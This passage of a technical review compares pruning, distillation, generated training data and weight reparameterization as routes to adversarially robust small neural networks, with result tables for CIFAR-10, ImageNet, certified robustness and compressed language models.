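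The theory behind this is weaker than the observation. A layer that passes on one input unchanged and ignores another also has an infinite condition number, but it does not amplify anything. An infinite value means the formula gives no guarantee, but it does not show that the network is fragile.

Timpl (2022), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, tried to separate sparsity from the loss of capacity by making networks wider and deeper as they became sparser. Up to a certain sparsity, the sparse networks matched and often beat the dense ones in accuracy and robustness. Timpl therefore attributes the rapid drop in robustness after compression to lost capacity. At very high sparsity, both accuracy and robustness declined because the layers were too loosely connected. The gains at lower sparsity suggest that a sparse structure can help even if the network inherits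 nothing from a trained large one.

### Choosing a mask that tolerates small changes

Flatness is another possible form of implicit regularization. A solution is flat if the loss barely rises when the trained values change a little, and sharp if it rises steeply. Flat solutions often do better on new data. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the importance scores that HYDRA and HARP use to choose a mask. Suppose a layer's mask has room for one more weight, and the next two scores are 0.0601 and 0.0600. A tiny change in either score can change which weight is kept, and many such swaps can change the loss a lot.

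S2AP trains the scores s to give a low adversarial loss even after the worst small change z:

$$\min_{s}\;\max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma\|s_l\|}\; \hat{L}\big(m(s+z)\odot\theta\big)$$

Here L̂ is the adversarial loss, θ the fixed trained weights and m the mask. The limit applies in each layer l, with γ between 0.001 and 0.0075. For each batch, the algorithm attacks the images, changes the scores in one step to raise the loss, and computes the gradient at the changed scores. It then updates the scores and removes z. This made the mask search about 15% slower on average.

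Piras, Zhao and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs, spent 20 epochs choosing the pruning mask, and fine-tuned for another 100. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack. The unpruned network scored 49.36%.

| Weights removed | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86 | 50.10 | 47.55 | 48.30 |
| 90% | 49.47 | 50.34 | 46.76 | 47.27 |
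| 95% | 48.29 | 49.50 | 42.95 | 44.21 |
| 99% | 42.24 | 42.98 | 36.10 | 37.24 |

Across 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, including some with VGG-16 and a WideResNet, S2AP raised robust accuracy in 23, by 0.7 points on average and 1.3 at most. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. On ImageNet the gains ranged from 1.0 to 4.1 points. Results on SVHN were more erratic, with one network gaining 11 points and another losing 5.

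Two features of the experiment favoured S2AP. The experiment used whichever of six γ values gave the highest robust accuracy, while the original methods had no such setting to tune. Fine-tuning also differed, because only the S2AP networks trained against small changes to their weights as well as to the images.

Results from before fine-tuning avoid the second problem. In these, S2AP's masks were more robust in 21 of 24 CIFAR-10 comparisons. The largest differences were in VGG-16 with 99% of its weights removed, where S2AP raised robust accuracy from 24.2% to 36.4% for HARP and from 20.5% to 29.7% for HYDRA. After fine-tuning, both leads shrank to less than one point. A more stable mask therefore gives a much better starting point at extreme pruning ratios, but further adversarial training removes most of the advantage.

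Flatness alone does not seem to explain the benefit. Piras, Zhao and colleagues also searched for ResNet-18 masks while making small changes to the weights instead of the scores. In all eight comparisons, these masks were less robust than those from the original methods, which made no such changes.

HARP with S2AP produced networks more robust than the unpruned ones they came from, for all three architectures and with up to 95% of the weights removed. This fits the idea that pruning regularizes, but the pruned networks also had 120 more epochs of pruning and fine-tuning, and no unpruned network had the same extra training. S2AP compares pruning methods only with each other, so it gives no direct evidence about small networks trained from scratch.

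### How to tell regularization from easier optimization

Measuring robust accuracy on both training and test images would separate the two explanations. The hypothetical figures below show robust accuracy for a small network trained from scratch and for two pruned networks that beat it by the same amount on test images.

| Small network | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 44 | 38 |
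| Pruned, if optimization is easier | 49 | 41 |
| Pruned, if pruning regularizes | 43 | 41 |

The comparison would need to use the same attack on both networks. It should also include both the best and last epochs, because pruning might work partly by reducing robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

Pruning can both improve training and regularize the network. In ordinary training, Jin and Carbin (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, found that pruning lowered the training loss at some pruning ratios and, at others, added regularization that reduced the harm from noisy examples. They attributed the first effect to the longer training that pruning involves and the second to the network's smaller size. They compared pruned networks with the original dense network. Between two networks of equal final size,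 the effect of size should largely cancel out, so longer training is the more likely source of any gap.

Regularization also probably doesn't explain the largest gains in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Those gains were over networks trained from scratch that gave the same answer for every image, and so had failed to fit even the training data. Among the ResNets that did learn, the gain was largest at width factor 1, where the network has fewer than 100,000 weights and is probably too small to overfit much. Regularization is a more plausible explanation for the gains in larger networks, but those gains were mostly smaller.

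The closest measurement under adversarial training comes from Chen and colleagues, who report that their sparse training methods reduced the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images by 34.44% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The test accuracy of their sparse networks was usually close to that of the dense one, so most of the reduction probably came from lower accuracy on the training images, as one would expect from a regularizer. But their main comparison is with a full-size dense network, so having fewer weights could explain the whole reduction. Nobody appears to have reported robust training and test accuracy for both a network pruned after adversarial training and a small dense network trained from scratch.

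## Can a small network catch up by other means?

If pruning helps mainly because small networks train badly from random weights, other ways of helping them train should work too. One is to raise the perturbation budget gradually. Researchers have also taught small networks to copy the outputs of large robust ones, trained them on millions of generated images, and added parameters used only during training.

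### Learning from a large network's outputs

In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained network, usually a larger one (the teacher). The dataset may label a photograph as a cat, while the teacher assigns 80% to cat, 15% to dog and 5% to everything else. These probabilities, called soft labels, give the student more information than the single correct answer.

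Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined distillation with adversarial training. Their method, ARD, minimizes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t_\theta(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(S^t_\theta(x),\,y\big)\right]$$

S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and PGD chooses δ to raise the student's loss on the correct label y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes, where p comes from the teacher and q from the student.

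The temperature t divides a network's scores before they become probabilities. At t = 1, scores of 5, 2 and 0 become about 95%, 5% and 1%. At t = 30, the setting for CIFAR-10, they become 36%, 33% and 31%, so the student also has to match the teacher on unlikely classes. In most experiments α is 1, which removes the second term. The student then learns to give the teacher's answer for the clean image on every altered version the attacker can make.

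This route still needs a large, adversarially trained network during training. But the student starts from random weights and takes no trained values or mask from the large network. It receives only the large network's output for each input, so it can have a completely different architecture. Goldblum and colleagues saw this as an advantage over pruning, which keeps the original depth and may not speed the network up, but they did not compare the two experimentally.

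The teacher has to be robust. Without a teacher, MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, reached 46.90% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Using ARD with teachers that had only ordinary training lowered its accuracy to 42.51% and 44.61%. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation is an efficient way to transfer it.

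### How much distillation gains

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the dataset's labels from training altogether. Their method, RSLAD, minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big)$$

where the attack chooses x′ to push the student as far as possible from the teacher's clean output. In ARD, the attack uses the correct label instead.

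The table compares distilled students with the same networks trained by plain adversarial training and by TRADES, a variant that penalizes changes in predictions under attack. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The results from Goldblum and colleagues use 20-step PGD, and the others use AutoAttack.

| Study | Student | Adversarial training | TRADES | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
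| Goldblum and colleagues | MobileNetV2 | 80.50/46.90 | 83.59/44.79 | 82.63/50.42 |
| Zi and colleagues | MobileNetV2 | 82.48/46.32 | 80.57/47.17 | 83.40/50.17 |
| Zi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 83.38/45.83 | 81.93/49.23 | 83.38/51.49 |
| Lee and Chung | MobileNetV2 | 83.52/41.54 | 81.79/46.50 | 82.04/49.88 |
| Lee and Chung | ResNet-18 | 84.27/40.85 | 82.70/46.46 | 85.78/52.69 |

The last two rows come from *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025). Distillation beats the better of the two baselines by 2.3 to 6.2 points of robust accuracy, about as much as pruning gained over networks that trained successfully from scratch. Distillation usually reduces clean accuracy little or not at all. The gain was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where a student the size of ResNet-18 reached 57.16/23.42, compared with 42.06/13.33 for TRADES.

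The baselines are again uneven. Lee and Chung's TRADES ResNet-18 is 2.8 points less robust than that of Zi and colleagues, who trained their distilled networks for 300 epochs and their TRADES baseline for 100. A stronger recipe for training without a teacher narrows the gap further. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) report 50.64% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained this way on the standard images. They used TRADES with a smoother activation function and averaged the weights during training. Their network is slightly larger than the usual ResNet-18, but its robust accuracy is within a point of the RSLAD student's.

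### Whether the teacher has to be large

A small network can get much of the gain from distillation without a large teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into a new ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. Others have reached about 49% with the same architecture under similar attacks, so the first network was unusually weak, and part of the gain probably only made up for that. MobileNetV2 reached 50.22% when distilled from the same weak ResNet-18, and only 50.42% when distilled from a WideResNet with 46.2 million weights and 56.61% robust accuracy.

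Zi and colleagues started from a better baseline and saw a smaller effect. Their ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.23% to 50.75% with a teacher of its own size, and to 51.49% with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without a larger teacher, although the second round of training was also longer. The extra training in the pruning route could help in the same way.

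A very strong teacher can make its student less robust. Zi and colleagues found that student robustness fell slightly when the teacher was larger than WideResNet-34-10, dropping to 50.27% with the largest teacher. They suggested that a very complex teacher is too hard for a small student to imitate.

Lee and Chung tested this explanation with 15 robust teachers and six distillation methods, always with a ResNet-18 student. The most robust teacher, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, produced students that averaged 43.17%, less than training with TRADES alone. A teacher with 56.94% produced students that averaged 51.87%, and the best of them reached 53.45%. Teacher size showed no consistent relationship with the students' robustness.

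Distillation worked better when attacks on the student also affected the teacher. An image counts as transferable if perturbing it to attack the student moves the teacher's output closer to what it would be under a direct attack than to what it is on the clean image. With the best teacher, 98% of the training images were transferable, compared with 20% for the most robust teacher. A teacher that is barely affected stays confident, so its soft labels are almost the same as the dataset's labels, and the student overfits. With RSLAD, students of the most robust teacher lost 5.4 points of robust accuracy between their best and last epochs, while students of the best teacher lost 0.15.

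Lee and Chung therefore weight each image by the uncertainty (entropy) of the teacher's output on the attacked version. With the most robust teacher, the student scored 50.34%, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier method. This gain only brings a difficult teacher up to the level of an ordinary one. With a suitable teacher, their method scored 52.69%, compared with 52.55% for the existing method IGDM.

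One teacher in the experiment was about the size of a ResNet-18 and had 58.50% robust accuracy, while its students reached between 43.62% and 50.46%. The students' size cannot explain this gap of at least eight points, because the teacher was only slightly larger (12.6 million weights against 11.2 million). However, the teacher had trained on far more images.

### Training on generated images

That teacher came from Gowal and colleagues, who made the extra images without collecting any new photographs. They trained two networks on the standard 50,000 CIFAR-10 images: a diffusion model, which generates new images by gradually removing noise, and an ordinary classifier with 95.68% clean accuracy. The classifier labelled the generated images. They then trained the robust network on a mixture of real and generated images:

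$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,c(x))\right]$$

Here c(x) is the ordinary classifier's label and α is the weight on real images. This method also needs other networks during training, but none of them is robust, so any robustness in the small network comes from its own adversarial training.

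The next table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a related attack, counting whichever result was worse.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Standard images only | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.6 | 50.64 | not reported | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 266.8 | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

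The ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images was more robust than a WideResNet that had 21 times as many weights but was trained without those images. Large networks also benefit from the generated images, so the extra data did not remove the advantage of size. The gap between the smallest and largest network was 6.5 points on standard data and 7.6 points with the generated images.

The last column also reflects longer training, with 2,000 epochs instead of 400. Each epoch is 50,000 images, so 2,000 epochs cover 100 million, and generated images rarely repeat. This limits the overfitting that long adversarial training usually causes. For WideResNet-28-10, about 70% of the total gain came with the first million generated images and 400 epochs of training. No such breakdown exists for the ResNet-18.

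The quality of the generated images matters, probably more so for small networks. Gowal and colleagues argue that a network with unlimited capacity could learn from almost any varied images with correct labels, while a limited one has to use its capacity on realistic images. In their tests, WideResNet-28-10 reached only 55.37% with very blurry images drawn from a simple Gaussian model of each class, compared with 60.73% with images from the diffusion model.

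### Small networks on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Only two of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Lee and Chung took from it are the size of a ResNet-18, and both date from 2021. One is the 87.35/58.50 network above. The other, by Sehwag and colleagues, has 11.2 million weights and scored 84.59/55.54. It was also trained on generated images.

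Results for large networks have improved since then. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better diffusion model and reached 70.69% robust accuracy with WideResNet-70-16, 4.6 points more than Gowal and colleagues had with the same architecture. The best model on the list has 366 million weights and reaches 73.71%. A ResNet-18 would probably benefit from the newer images too, but the list has no ResNet-18 trained on them.

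These scores are weak evidence about pruning, because the older pruned networks differ in size, architecture and data. HYDRA's VGG-16 kept 1.5 million weights after 90% pruning, used 500,000 additional real images instead of generated ones, and scored 45.5% under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 that scored 58.50% has about eight times as many weights. Even before pruning, the VGG-16 scored only 48.3%.

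The studies also use "small" for very different sizes. Ye and colleagues used ResNet-18 as their large starting network, and their smallest ResNets had fewer than 100,000 weights. MobileNetV2, the smallest student in the distillation studies, has 2.3 million. These studies therefore do not show whether distillation or generated data would help the tiny networks for which pruning made the biggest difference.

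### Twice the parameters at the same width

A wide network has more parameters to train, but it also has more filters and computes more features. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, added parameters without adding width. Their method, Twin-Rep, writes each weight as a product of two trainable factors:

$$\theta = W_1 \odot W_2$$

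Both arrays have the same shape as θ, so the number of trainable values doubles. After training, one multiplication merges the factors, so the finished network is as large and as fast as an ordinary one. A variant, Channel-Rep, multiplies each layer's weights by a trainable square matrix that mixes its output channels. This matrix also merges into the weights.

If extra parameters alone made adversarial training easier, the factorized network should beat an ordinary one of the same width. The ablation on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with pruning at epoch 30 of 100, allows this comparison.

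| Removed | Ordinary weights | Twin-Rep | Channel-Rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 81.5/51.1 | 81.2/50.0 | 81.6/50.1 |
| 70% of weights | 80.2/49.1 | 79.5/49.6 | 80.8/49.4 |
| 90% of weights | 78.0/48.2 | 78.8/49.3 | 79.8/48.2 |
| 99% of weights | 71.2/40.5 | 76.2/47.1 | 73.3/44.0 |
| 50% of filters | 78.0/47.4 | 77.8/48.1 | 79.1/48.6 |
| 70% of filters | 69.7/37.1 | 74.5/45.9 | 77.4/47.7 |

Without pruning, the extra parameters lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point, and they did not help on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet either. This is evidence against the idea that a large network trains well simply because it has more parameters. The evidence is incomplete because a full-width ResNet-18 already trains without difficulty, so the extra parameters had little to improve. A factorized network at width factor 1 would be a better test.

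The benefit appears only after pruning, and it grows with the pruning ratio. This is because the loss has little effect on a small weight when that weight is the product of two factors, W₁ and W₂. If g is the gradient for an ordinary weight and η is the learning rate, one update changes the product by about −ηg(W₁² + W₂²). When both factors are 0.5, the weight is 0.25 and the multiplier W₁² + W₂² is 0.5. When both are 0.1, the weight is 0.01 and the multiplier is only 0.02.

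Weight decay shrinks both factors at every step. For a given weight θ = W₁W₂, the smallest value of W₁² + W₂² is 2|θ|, so decay on the factors acts much like a penalty on |θ|, a standard way to push weights to zero. Most of the products end up close to zero, and removing them does little damage. A fully trained VGG-16 with Twin-Rep kept its robustness when Li, Qiu and colleagues removed 99% of its weights without any fine-tuning.

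They credit both this sparsity and the doubled parameters for the results, but the unpruned networks don't support the second explanation. Another test shows that the factors have to stay separate throughout training. When they multiplied the two arrays once at the start and then trained the merged weights, the network ended up much like an ordinary one.

Twin-Rep therefore prepares a network for pruning but does not replace pruning. With 99% of the weights removed and extra training images for all methods, VGG-16's accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.1% with Twin-Rep and 37.2% with HYDRA. On WideResNet-28-4, the two methods were almost equal, at 42.9% and 42.8%. In the later benchmark by Piras and colleagues, other methods performed best.

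The large gains in the table also do not show that pruning beats training a small network. Removing 70% of the filters from every layer leaves about 9% of the weights. Chen and colleagues trained a small dense network with 10% of ResNet-18's weights, and it scored 77.13/46.81 without any pruning. Ordinary pruning, at 69.7/37.1, is almost ten points less robust than this small network, and Channel-Rep is about one point more robust. Differences in the attacks and training schedules could account for that one point, so most of Channel-Rep's gain over ordinary pruning only made up for how poorly ordinary pruning performs.

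### Distilled and pruned networks of similar size

The distillation studies compare dense networks with each other, and Li, Qiu and colleagues compare pruning methods. But MobileNetV2 has about as many weights as a ResNet-18 with 80% of its weights pruned, so the two can be compared indirectly. The ResNet-18 results below come from the S2AP experiments by Piras, Zhao and colleagues. All networks were apparently trained on only the standard CIFAR-10 images, and all figures are for AutoAttack.

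| Network | Remaining weights (millions) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, TRADES | 2.3, dense | 47.17 |
| MobileNetV2, distilled with RSLAD | 2.3, dense | 50.17 |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 2.2, sparse | 47.55 |
| ResNet-18, HARP | 2.2, sparse | 48.86 |
| ResNet-18, HARP with S2AP | 2.2, sparse | 50.10 |

At this size, distillation does as well as the best of these pruning methods, and the dense network runs fast on any hardware. The sparse networks keep more of their robustness as they shrink. HARP with S2AP still reached 50.34% with half as many weights. The architectures and training recipes differ, so a gap of a point or two would be weak evidence that either route is better.

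*Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes a direct comparison at equal size, but its pruned networks also used distillation. Its method, PwoA, prunes a robust network with ADMM, using the unpruned original as the teacher. PwoA uses only clean images and penalizes each layer for keeping information about the image that does not help identify its class.

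A WideResNet-34-10 pruned to a sixteenth of its weights, about 2.9 million, was more robust under AutoAttack than a narrower version of similar size trained adversarially from scratch for 100 epochs. The difference was 10.47 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.35 points on CIFAR-100.

This lead is much larger than in most comparisons, probably because the baseline was weak. The pruned network had 43.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the narrow one must have had about 32.9%. Zi and colleagues reached 46.32% with plain adversarial training of MobileNetV2, which has fewer weights. The narrow network was also trained without a teacher, so the experiment could not have separated the effects of pruning and distillation even with a stronger baseline.

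### Whether the methods work better together

PwoA's other results show what distillation adds to pruning. The table gives the pruned networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the last two columns, Jian and colleagues replaced 20% of the clean training images with adversarial ones. The unpruned network scored 52.61% under AutoAttack.

| Weights kept | Ordinary loss | Distillation | PwoA | PwoA, 20% adversarial | HYDRA, 20% adversarial |
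|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.00 | 48.26 | 49.03 | 51.07 | 48.09 |
| 1/8 | 0.00 | 44.87 | 46.09 | 50.07 | 48.09 |
| 1/16 | 0.00 | 42.01 | 43.33 | 48.44 | 47.74 |

Pruning with clean images and an ordinary loss destroyed all robustness, while distillation preserved most of it without adversarial examples. When 20% of the training images were adversarial, PwoA beat HYDRA by 0.7 to 3.0 points and took slightly less time to train. But HYDRA normally trains on adversarial images throughout, and when both methods did so, PwoA was ahead in most but not all tests.

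Inherited weights seem to matter a great deal when distillation uses only clean images. With distillation alone, the network pruned to a sixteenth had 46.32% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust WideResNet-34-10 into a new MobileNetV2 in the same way, and the student reached only 21.69%. The pruned network started with robust weights and only had to stay robust, while MobileNetV2 had to become robust without training on attacked images. When they attacked the student during distillation, it reached 50.42% from random weights with the same teacher.

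## Does the advantage hold for certified robustness, larger datasets and language models?

Most of the comparisons so far measured accuracy under attack on small image datasets. A stronger attack could lower those figures, and the results may not hold for larger datasets or other kinds of network. There is less evidence beyond this setting, and most of it doesn't include a small network trained from scratch for comparison.

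A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if someone can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof. No attack within the budget, known or new, can push accuracy below this figure. An image without a proof may still be safe, because proof methods fast enough for neural networks are imprecise.

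### Why pruning makes proofs easier

Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest proof methods, follows a range of possible values through the network. If each input to a layer can move by at most r in either direction, its outputs can move by at most

$$r_{\text{out}} = |W|\, r_{\text{in}}$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the layer's weights. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and each input can move by 0.01. Its output can then move by 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.010. Without the third weight, the limit is 0.008. The proof succeeds if, at the end, the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. Certified training lowers a loss computed from ranges like these instead of from an attack.

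Removing weights therefore narrows the ranges, at least until retraining changes the weights that remain. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that, for networks that control simulated robots, pruning alone never lowers certified robustness, although training can lower it by enlarging the weights. This does not guarantee a useful network, since one with no weights left is perfectly robust but cannot do its task. In the experiments, one robot became more robust until about 40% of the weights were gone, after which it performed its task worse. For another, robustness collapsed beyond 50%.

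### A pruned large network against a dense small one

The HYDRA experiments included two certified training methods, CROWN-IBP and MixTrain, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Sehwag and colleagues trained two dense networks, CNN-large with 2.46 million weights and CNN-small with 0.21 million, but did not train a small network to match each pruned one. After 90% pruning, CNN-large keeps about 0.25 million weights, so it can be compared with the dense CNN-small, which is nearly the same size. The pairs below give clean accuracy, then verified accuracy.

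| Training and dataset | CNN-small, dense | CNN-large, dense | CNN-large, 90% pruned | Pruned network's lead over CNN-small in verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 | 53.3/42.0 | 58.0/45.5 | 59.1/47.0 | +5.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, SVHN | 59.9/40.8 | 68.5/47.1 | 68.8/48.9 | +8.1 |
| MixTrain, CIFAR-10 | 62.5/46.8 | 63.8/47.7 | 65.7/49.6 | +2.8 |
| MixTrain, SVHN | 72.5/48.4 | 77.0/56.9 | 78.4/57.9 | +9.5 |

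The pruned network does better on both measures in all four comparisons. With 95% of its weights removed, it has about 60% as many weights as CNN-small and still has higher verified accuracy in three of the four.

This is some of the more favourable evidence for pruning, but CNN-large has four convolutional layers and CNN-small has only two. In three of the four rows, most of the lead existed before pruning and could come from the extra depth. The pruned network is also sparse, so it keeps the width of CNN-large and needs more arithmetic than its number of weights suggests. A fairer baseline would be a dense network with the same layers as CNN-large but about a third of the width, which would have about as many weights as the pruned network.

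The pruned networks also had 120 more epochs of training, and this may explain why they beat even the unpruned CNN-large. Sehwag and colleagues take that improvement as a sign that pruning helps networks generalize. A separate table for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 points to another cause. Verified accuracy rises from 45.5% to 46.1% when 10% of the weights are removed, stays between 45.9% and 46.0% at the next four ratios, and is 46.1% again at 90%. A gain that is the same whether a tenth or nine tenths of the network goes probably comes from the additional training. (The two tables disagree about the network pruned by 90%, with 47.0% in one and 46.1% in the other. The lower figure would reduce the lead over CNN-small from 5.0 points to 4.1.)

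The same experiments also allow a comparison at about a tenth of that size, between CNN-large with 99% of its weights removed (about 25,000 left) and CNN-small with 90% removed (about 21,000 left). CNN-small had higher verified accuracy in three of the four cases. On CIFAR-10 it led by 42.9% to 39.4% with CROWN-IBP and by 41.0% to 35.3% with MixTrain. On SVHN with MixTrain, CNN-large scored 19.6% on both clean and verified accuracy, as a constant classifier would, while CNN-small reached 45.7%. Starting with a much larger network also made the final one worse in some of the MNIST experiments.

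Sehwag and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing, which works with larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority answer with a statistical guarantee. VGG-16's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.1% before pruning, 60.7% with 90% of the weights removed and 54.4% with 99% removed. They did not train a small dense network with this method.

### More robust, or only easier to verify?

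Higher verified accuracy can mean that a network resists more perturbations, or only that its resistance is easier to prove. Results in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) help distinguish the two.

They used a slower and more precise verifier that concentrates on unstable neurons, which are ReLU neurons whose input could be either positive or negative within the budget. If the input ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and if it ranges from −0.6 to −0.2, the output is always zero. If it ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, the verifier has to examine both cases separately or use a loose approximation. With 30 unstable neurons there could be about a billion combinations, so the verifier often runs out of time. Pruning reduced the share of unstable neurons.

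The next table shows results for a seven-layer network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255. The verifier had up to 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.4 | 68.6 | 1.5 | 279 |
| Smallest weights removed, 3% left | 62.2 | 55.4 | 23.5 | 135 |
| Network slimming, 35% of channels left | 56.9 | 49.6 | 26.0 | 73 |

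Slimming the network raised verified accuracy by up to 24.5 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 19. True robust accuracy lies between these two measures, so it is between 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network and between 26.0% and 49.6% for the slimmed one. The slimmed network may well be less robust than the unpruned one, even though the verifier can prove robustness on many more of its inputs.

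Pruning showed a clearer benefit with certified training. The unpruned network reached 54.1% clean accuracy and 43.0% verified accuracy. Removing the smallest weights until 13% remained raised these to 61.0% and 50.1%, and adding a penalty on unstable neurons gave 62.2% and 51.2%. Because clean accuracy also rose, easier verification cannot fully explain the gain. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, removing the smallest weights raised verified accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%, while the penalty gave 31.5%.

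Li and colleagues used lottery tickets, resetting the weights after each round of pruning and training again for 200 epochs. The extra rounds could therefore improve the mask but not give the final weights longer training, which removes one of the objections to HYDRA's figures. Resetting also worked better than keeping the trained weights. Networks that kept them tended to collapse in accuracy by the third round, although their learning rate was not restarted. Random masks did badly. Under certified training, the choice of mask therefore seems to matter much more than the trained values.

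Li and colleagues compare every pruned network with the unpruned original, so their results do not show how well a small dense network would have performed. They also report the best of the networks found during pruning and verify only 200 images. At that sample size, a figure near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, though testing every network on the same images makes the differences between networks somewhat more reliable.

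Li and colleagues' repeat of one HYDRA experiment gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Sehwag and colleagues had pruned 99% of the weights from CNN-large on SVHN and reported verified accuracy of 42.8% with HYDRA and 38.2% with removal of the smallest weights. Using the released code, Li and colleagues got 44.14% with HYDRA and 47.47% with removal of the smallest weights. The second method's gain of more than nine points put it ahead of HYDRA and is about as large as the biggest lead in the comparison of CNN-large with CNN-small.

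### ImageNet

ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger images than CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on it with a budget of 4/255, using a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. The unpruned network has 25.5 million weights and scored 60.2/32.0. The last two columns show how much of the unpruned network's robust accuracy remained after pruning with HYDRA, on ImageNet and in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments.

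| Weights removed | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA | Robust accuracy kept, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Robust accuracy kept, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.0/19.6 | 47.1/21.4 | 67% | 94% |
| 99% | 24.8/9.8 | 31.5/13.0 | 41% | 80% |

Pruning reduces robustness far more here, even though the pruned ResNet-50 keeps more weights than the pruned VGG-16. Fewer weights are probably redundant on a harder task. Removing the smallest weights in 20 steps instead of one barely helped at 95%, where robust accuracy rose from 19.6% to 19.9%, and hurt at 99%, where it fell from 9.8% to 8.4%.

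The experiment did not include a small network trained from scratch. A dense network with 1.3 million weights, the number left after 95% pruning, might do better or worse than 47.1/21.4. In 2025 experiments on ImageNet, S2AP improved on HYDRA and HARP, but these experiments also compared pruning methods only with each other. The 2025 compressibility study does not provide the missing comparison either, since the researchers fine-tuned its vision transformers at full size on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

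### Language models

Several studies of language models compare a compressed large model with a smaller one trained directly. However, none of the models went through adversarial training, and the researchers usually compressed them without retraining. The tests also mostly use fixed sets of altered texts, whereas PGD searches for the worst input for each network. These results therefore show how well compression preserves a model's existing robustness, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a model needs to be large to learn robustness.

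In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) asked how best to obtain a language model the size of one with 7 billion parameters. They used two methods to halve the size of three 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 2, its chat version and Vicuna. The first, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, 13 billion weights take 13 GB, close to the 14 GB that 7 billion take at the usual 16 bits. The second, pruning, removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit.

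Their adversarial test, AdvGLUE++, measures accuracy on language tasks after someone has altered the text to cause mistakes. The results depend on the method:

- **Trained directly.** The 7-billion chat version of LLaMA 2 scored more than five points higher than the 13-billion version. The advantage was less consistent for the other models.
- **Quantized to 8 bits.** These models scored about the same as the 13-billion originals on this test and on the others. For the LLaMA 2 chat model, that means the quantized version was also less robust than the small model trained directly.
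- **Pruned by half.** Hong and colleagues describe the results of pruning as inferior and inconsistent across their measures of usefulness and trustworthiness.

The larger model was not more robust than the smaller one before compression, so compression had no robustness advantage to preserve. Its advantage in compute is much clearer. Hong and colleagues note that training the two smallest LLaMA 2 models took about half a million GPU hours, while compressing a 13-billion-parameter model to 4 bits takes about half an hour on one GPU.

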